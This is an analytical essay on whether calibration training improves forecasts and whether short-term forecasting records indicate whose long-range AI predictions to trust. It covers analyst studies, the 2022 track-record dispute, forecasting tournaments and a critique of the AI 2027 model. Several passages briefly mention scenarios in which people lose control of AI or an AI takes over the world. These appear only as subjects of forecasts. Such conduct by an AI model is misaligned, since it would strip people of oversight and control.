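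Seventy analysts took the course online. It lasts three to four hours and includes six videos and six calibration tests with feedback. Trainees learn Hubbard's usual techniques, including the equivalent bet test, and adjust their answers based on their past results. The analysts took a test about a week before the course and typically a day or two after it. Each time, they answered 20 true/false questions and gave 90% intervals for 20 others. All the questions were about the populations of large cities, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo. This subject was new to the analysts because the course used mixed trivia, though in the same two formats.

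| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals containing the answer | about 38% | about 74% |
| Average confidence on true/false questions | about 70% | about 62% |
| True/false answers that were right | 80% | 76% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the averages and test statistics that Kelly and Mandel published.)

The analysts' intervals improved greatly but were still overconfident after the course. On the true/false questions, the analysts started out underconfident and became more so, with the gap between their confidence and their accuracy growing from about 10 points to about 14. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence in both formats. They point out that they would have judged the course highly effective if they had used only intervals, and harmful if they had used only true/false questions.

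### Lower confidence or better self-knowledge?

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. If the analysts had learned to judge how much they know, they would have widened their intervals and raised their confidence on the true/false questions. They did widen their intervals, which reduced their overconfidence, but they also became less confident on the true/false questions, where they had not been overconfident, and their calibration there got worse. If this interpretation is right, the course would make a perfectly calibrated person underconfident.

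The course's content makes this plausible. It tells trainees that they will probably be overconfident, especially at first, and its examples are mostly about overconfidence. Its results tables have two grades of overconfidence, slight and extreme, but only one of underconfidence. Trainees also have to find reasons why they may be wrong, but never why they may be right.

Kelly and Mandel's second piece of evidence is less convincing. If the course had strengthened a general skill of self-monitoring, the analysts who improved most on intervals should also have improved most on true/false questions, but they did not. If the course had instead lowered everyone's general confidence by different amounts, those who became much more cautious on intervals should also have become much more cautious on true/false questions, and that correlation was missing too. Each test was also short. With 20 questions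 and a true accuracy of 80%, luck alone typically moves a person's score by about nine percentage points, enough to hide a modest correlation. The analysts may have learned two separate habits, giving wider ranges and choosing lower percentages.

The lack of a control group matters more for the true/false result than for the intervals. The analysts got slightly fewer true/false questions right the second time. That difference could be chance, but an untrained group would have shown whether the second set was harder. Taking a similar test again is unlikely to explain why the hit rate on the intervals doubled, because the control group in Adelaide took three tests in a row without improving.

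*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants judged which of two cities was larger and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback, and a second group learned after each question whether they were right. A third group also saw a score under Greenberg's Practical rule and, after each block of questions, how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

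This result is evidence against the idea that scores alone can teach people to be calibrated. The 1980 trainees had gone over their results with an experimenter, and Hubbard's trainees are explicitly told to doubt their answers. Perhaps the discussion and the instructions produce most of the improvement. However, feedback can only help people who are miscalibrated, and the analysts in the earlier study had not been overconfident on this kind of question. If Martin and Mandel's participants were already close to calibrated, the feedback had little to correct.

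In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested a warning with no personal feedback, almost the opposite treatment. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, mostly on current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time.

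A randomly chosen group first read a briefing, which took two minutes on average. It showed the calibration curve of earlier participants and explained that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. The group's average Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the control group. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution.

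So people can improve their scores considerably without learning anything about which of their beliefs are reliable. This supports Kelly and Mandel's reading of what such training can do, although Friedman cites their study simply as a success. The briefing also did not fix most of the problem. Officials who had read it still scored worse on average than 0.250, the score they would have received for answering 50% to every question.

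Friedman's results also support the main reply to Kelly and Mandel, that lowering confidence is worth doing if people are badly overconfident. Kelly and Mandel accept this for organisations that know their experts have this problem. The Brier score supports the reply too, because its penalty for miscalibration is the square of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The penalty is about 0.11 for an official who says 90% and is right 57% of the time, but only 0.02 for an analyst who says 62% and is right 76% of the time. Lowering confidence doesn't have to reduce resolution either, since a person who changes every 90% to 60% and every 10% to 40% still separates the same two groups of statements.

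It is hard to know how large a correction to make. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to consider a chance closer to 60% than 90%. This would have been bad advice for the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, whose 95% forecasts came true about 90% of the time. It could also harm intelligence analysts' daily work. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than a thousand forecasts by Canadian analysts and found underconfidence, possibly because analysts expect to be blamed for confident mistakes. Friedman's officials were answering a survey quickly and from intuition, so they too may be less overconfident in considered reports. Forecasters can tell which case applies to them from their own record on similar questions, if it is long enough, but not from a general warning.

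### How long the gains last

Most of these studies measured the effect of training almost immediately afterward. Kelly and Mandel retested their analysts after an average of 2.2 days, and Friedman's officials took his survey right after reading the briefing. Friedman says repeated surveys would be needed to tell a lasting skill from a temporary effect.

Evidence over longer periods is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their trainees were still well calibrated months later, but they tested only 15 people, and the test's difficulty happened to suit them. In Adelaide, 31 of the 54 participants had previously taken a course that taught calibration. They were about as overconfident as the other participants, and the new training helped both groups equally. Nobody had measured whether the earlier course worked at the time, so it may never have worked, or its effects may have worn off.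 The students in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study kept forecasting for 11 weeks, but the gain was modest throughout.

The tournament provides the best evidence that training can last. Moore and colleagues were surprised to find that the trained forecasters' advantage in calibration held up over a whole forecasting year of about nine months. People in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first, so practice and scores were not enough to produce the benefit, though they may have been necessary to preserve it. Forecasters could reopen the training material at any time, and they saw updated Brier scores each time a question closed. Hubbard's course ends by urging trainees to keep scoring their real estimates. The tournament results are consistent with that advice but can't confirm it, because every forecaster received scores and there was no comparison group of trained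 people without them.

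## Calibration as a credential in forecasts about AI

The Good Judgment Project's trained forecasters kept their advantage for about nine months. The main disagreements about AI concern longer periods: when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and whether people will then lose control of them. People have to decide whom to believe before the answers are known, so some look at how well a forecaster has done on shorter-term questions.

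One LessWrong writer argued that calibration practice should help with long-range predictions too. Most people are wildly overconfident, the writer reasoned, and training lowers their confidence. Since it is hard to become as underconfident as most people are overconfident, training should improve forecasts in general. The writer knew of no study showing that practice on short-term predictions helps with long-term ones, but saw no reason why long-term predictions would be an exception.

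Training made Kelly and Mandel's analysts less confident even where they were already underconfident, which is one reason for doubt. Lower confidence also does little to settle disagreements about AI. Suppose two people learn to give wider ranges for the year when AI will match human workers. One now says 2028 to 2060 and the other says 2050 to 2120. Both may be perfectly calibrated on trivia, but they still disagree about where the middle of the range should be. Getting the middle right requires knowledge of the subject, which calibration drills don't teach.

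### The 2022 dispute over track records

In spring 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimate for when a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive about five years earlier, and a month later they did so again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who has long warned about AI, mocked them on Twitter for changing their minds so slowly and predictably. One of the forecasters explained that he had moved from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato, a new system that handled both language and games. The Metaculus question required a single system to do both, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one.

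*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who constantly warns of a recession, never says when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. On this view, a track record consists of forecasts published in advance, with probabilities and wording clear enough for everyone to agree on the outcome, and with enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had no such record. He had declined to name years, partly because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions.

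The comments under the post show why a strict standard is useful. One reader credited Yudkowsky with buying stocks on March 23, 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Another linked to a list of public bets, which showed that Yudkowsky had lost two and won none. Yudkowsky counted one of his own tweets as a successful prediction because it had implied that the Metaculus estimate would move again within three years. But that estimate was so unstable that a five-year move was likely anyway. It went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038.

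Jotto999 also responded to the objection that short-term questions can't test long-term judgment. Perhaps no one does better than chance on 30-year questions, but if some people do, they are more likely to be those who were at least calibrated on three-year questions.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never claimed to have a forecasting record in this sense, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Their best argument was that he had been right early about things that are hard to turn into scored questions. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have proved Hanson wrong. Yudkowsky had also treated AGI as important and nearer than people thought, when others dismissed it or put it 50 to 100 years away. A person can have a good model of the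 world without being able to make precise forecasts from it. For example, an investor may know that a stock is overpriced but not when it will fall.

Paul Christiano, who had his own disagreements with Yudkowsky, thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 had held up better than Hanson's. But he thought Yudkowsky looked wrong on a central point, that a handful of people could build an AI that quickly took over the world. By 2022, AI projects cost billions of dollars. Old arguments like these contain evidence, but who seems more accurate depends on which claims a reader counts.

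The strict standard has a drawback too, because it would require readers to ignore the judgment of most people who know the subject. In a later review of the post, David Manheim agreed with its main point but noted that relatively few people in the community have significant forecasting records. Rob Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky, guessed that a hundred scored predictions about AI benchmarks would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence on how well someone reasons about AGI.

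The argument then moved from dates to the risk of human extinction. Jotto999 thought that people who were nearly certain of extinction overstated the odds by a factor of about 1,000, partly because forecasters with good records gave much lower figures. Another commenter asked how anyone could demonstrate calibration about extinction, since nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if it happened.

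Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on one disagreement. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano predicted that the result would be mostly noise. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two, as much as one toss of heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one.

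### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term danger. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

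Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
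| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

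Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned. Someone can therefore earn a good record by expecting little change, and then do badly when a field speeds up.

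The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. It concluded that short-term accuracy has so far provided only limited evidence about whose risk estimates to trust. This does not prove that forecasting skill is useless for estimating long-term risk. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and if the scores mostly reflect luck, they would hide a real link. Still, the tournament does not support claims that the best forecasters are relaxed about AI or that they are alarmed by it.

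More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Questions that share a cause

It is hard to say how badly the superforecasters did on AI. Some events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance will happen, but surprises on all three benchmarks look much worse. If the results were independent, the chance of all three under the superforecasters' forecasts would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 0.13% (roughly one in 740).

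But the results were not independent. All three benchmarks test language models, so a better way of training those models can raise every score at once. In the extreme case, where one breakthrough produces all three results, the superforecasters would have been surprised only once. The probability of all three results could then be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 7.2%.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the experts. Under independence, the experts' figures multiply to 2.3%, about 17 times the superforecasters' 0.13%. With a single shared cause, the comparison could be as close as 21.4% to 7.2%, a factor of three. So the three results could be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI or fairly weak evidence. (These are group averages, so the sums only illustrate the problem.)

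In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Seidenfeld concluded that surveys meant to produce calibration curves are useless unless their users account for the connections between the questions. Adding more questions of the same kind helps little. If a forecaster's errors on any two AI questions have a correlation of 0.5, the average error on *n* questions is as noisy as the average on *n* / (1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent ones. Four questions are then equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. The real correlation is unknown, but a long list of benchmark forecasts from a single year may contain very little information about who understands AI.

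Seidenfeld also warned that judging people by their calibration over a short run encourages them to hedge. A forecaster who knows that 40% of a site's questions usually come true can look well calibrated by answering 40% to all of them. A Brier score gives less credit for this than a calibration chart does, so it makes a better credential.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who took AI more seriously were closer to the mark on benchmarks. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project of Sage, the nonprofit behind Fatebook, began collecting forecasts for 2025. It received 421 entries, mostly from people who followed its newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The results come from an analysis published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress:

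| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
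| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, so the interval figure for that row may be out of date.)

The median forecaster underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Most also underestimated how soon AI would be able to help people make biological or chemical weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for such weapons from medium to high, which it did.

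Overall, about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected under perfect calibration, but the 906 intervals cover only seven quantities, and the hit rate ranged from 58% to 87% depending on the question. If the survey had included another question like the one on revenue, the same people would have looked overconfident. Intervals were also optional, so the people who gave them may have been the more practised forecasters.

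As in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term view was better. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Some researchers expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AI is decades from replacing most workers.

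Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in the survey, reviewed her own entries on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She then made new predictions for 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that by August AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead of her expectations in mathematics. She had given a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal by the end of the year, and she judged that this had already happened in spirit.

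That doesn't make her 20% a mistake. She had made five predictions at that level, so she should have expected one to come true, and by August one had. Five predictions are too few to test her calibration, and four months of the year remained.

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, entries closed on January 25. Final scores won't be available until the year is over.

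The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize. The experts disagreed widely, but the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much less progress than the heads of AI companies did when they warned that superintelligence was imminent.

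The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the institute wants to identify the panel's most accurate members and see what they believe about other topics. This treats accuracy as a credential, and the problem of shared causes applies here too. The panel updated its AGI forecasts in June 2026, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes, but the new forecasts are also opinions, so they do not test the old ones.

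### AI 2027: the forecasters and their model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Its authors included Kokotajlo, one of Yudkowsky's defenders in 2022, and Eli Lifland, a founder of Sage. They presented it as the work of experienced forecasters and published a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Some of the group's staff also did well in the 2025 survey: Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st.

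A computational physicist read the model's code and ignored the forecasters' reputations. The model tracks the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In one version, which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks by the end of 2028. The date would be the same even if AI could initially complete only tasks that take a person a nanosecond. The physicist found little justification for choosing this curve.

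The authors paid the physicist $500 for finding errors and agreed to fix several of them. They still thought AI might outperform the best programmers by 2027, and they challenged critics to build a better model. But a critic can show that an equation lacks support without offering a rival forecast, and a ranking in a survey can't provide that support. A flaw in the equation doesn't prove the authors' dates wrong either, since they also relied on their own judgment.

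In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it did not want one subject to dominate the result.

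The length of programming tasks grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reaches the scenario's dates. But the forecasters had publicized an erroneous graph, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve. The same measurements therefore count as a success or a clear miss depending on which curve was the prediction.

Even the better result doesn't make the model's long-range forecast reliable. The physicist fitted two curves to the task lengths measured so far, and both matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches infinity and the other reaches tasks that take a person a few months.
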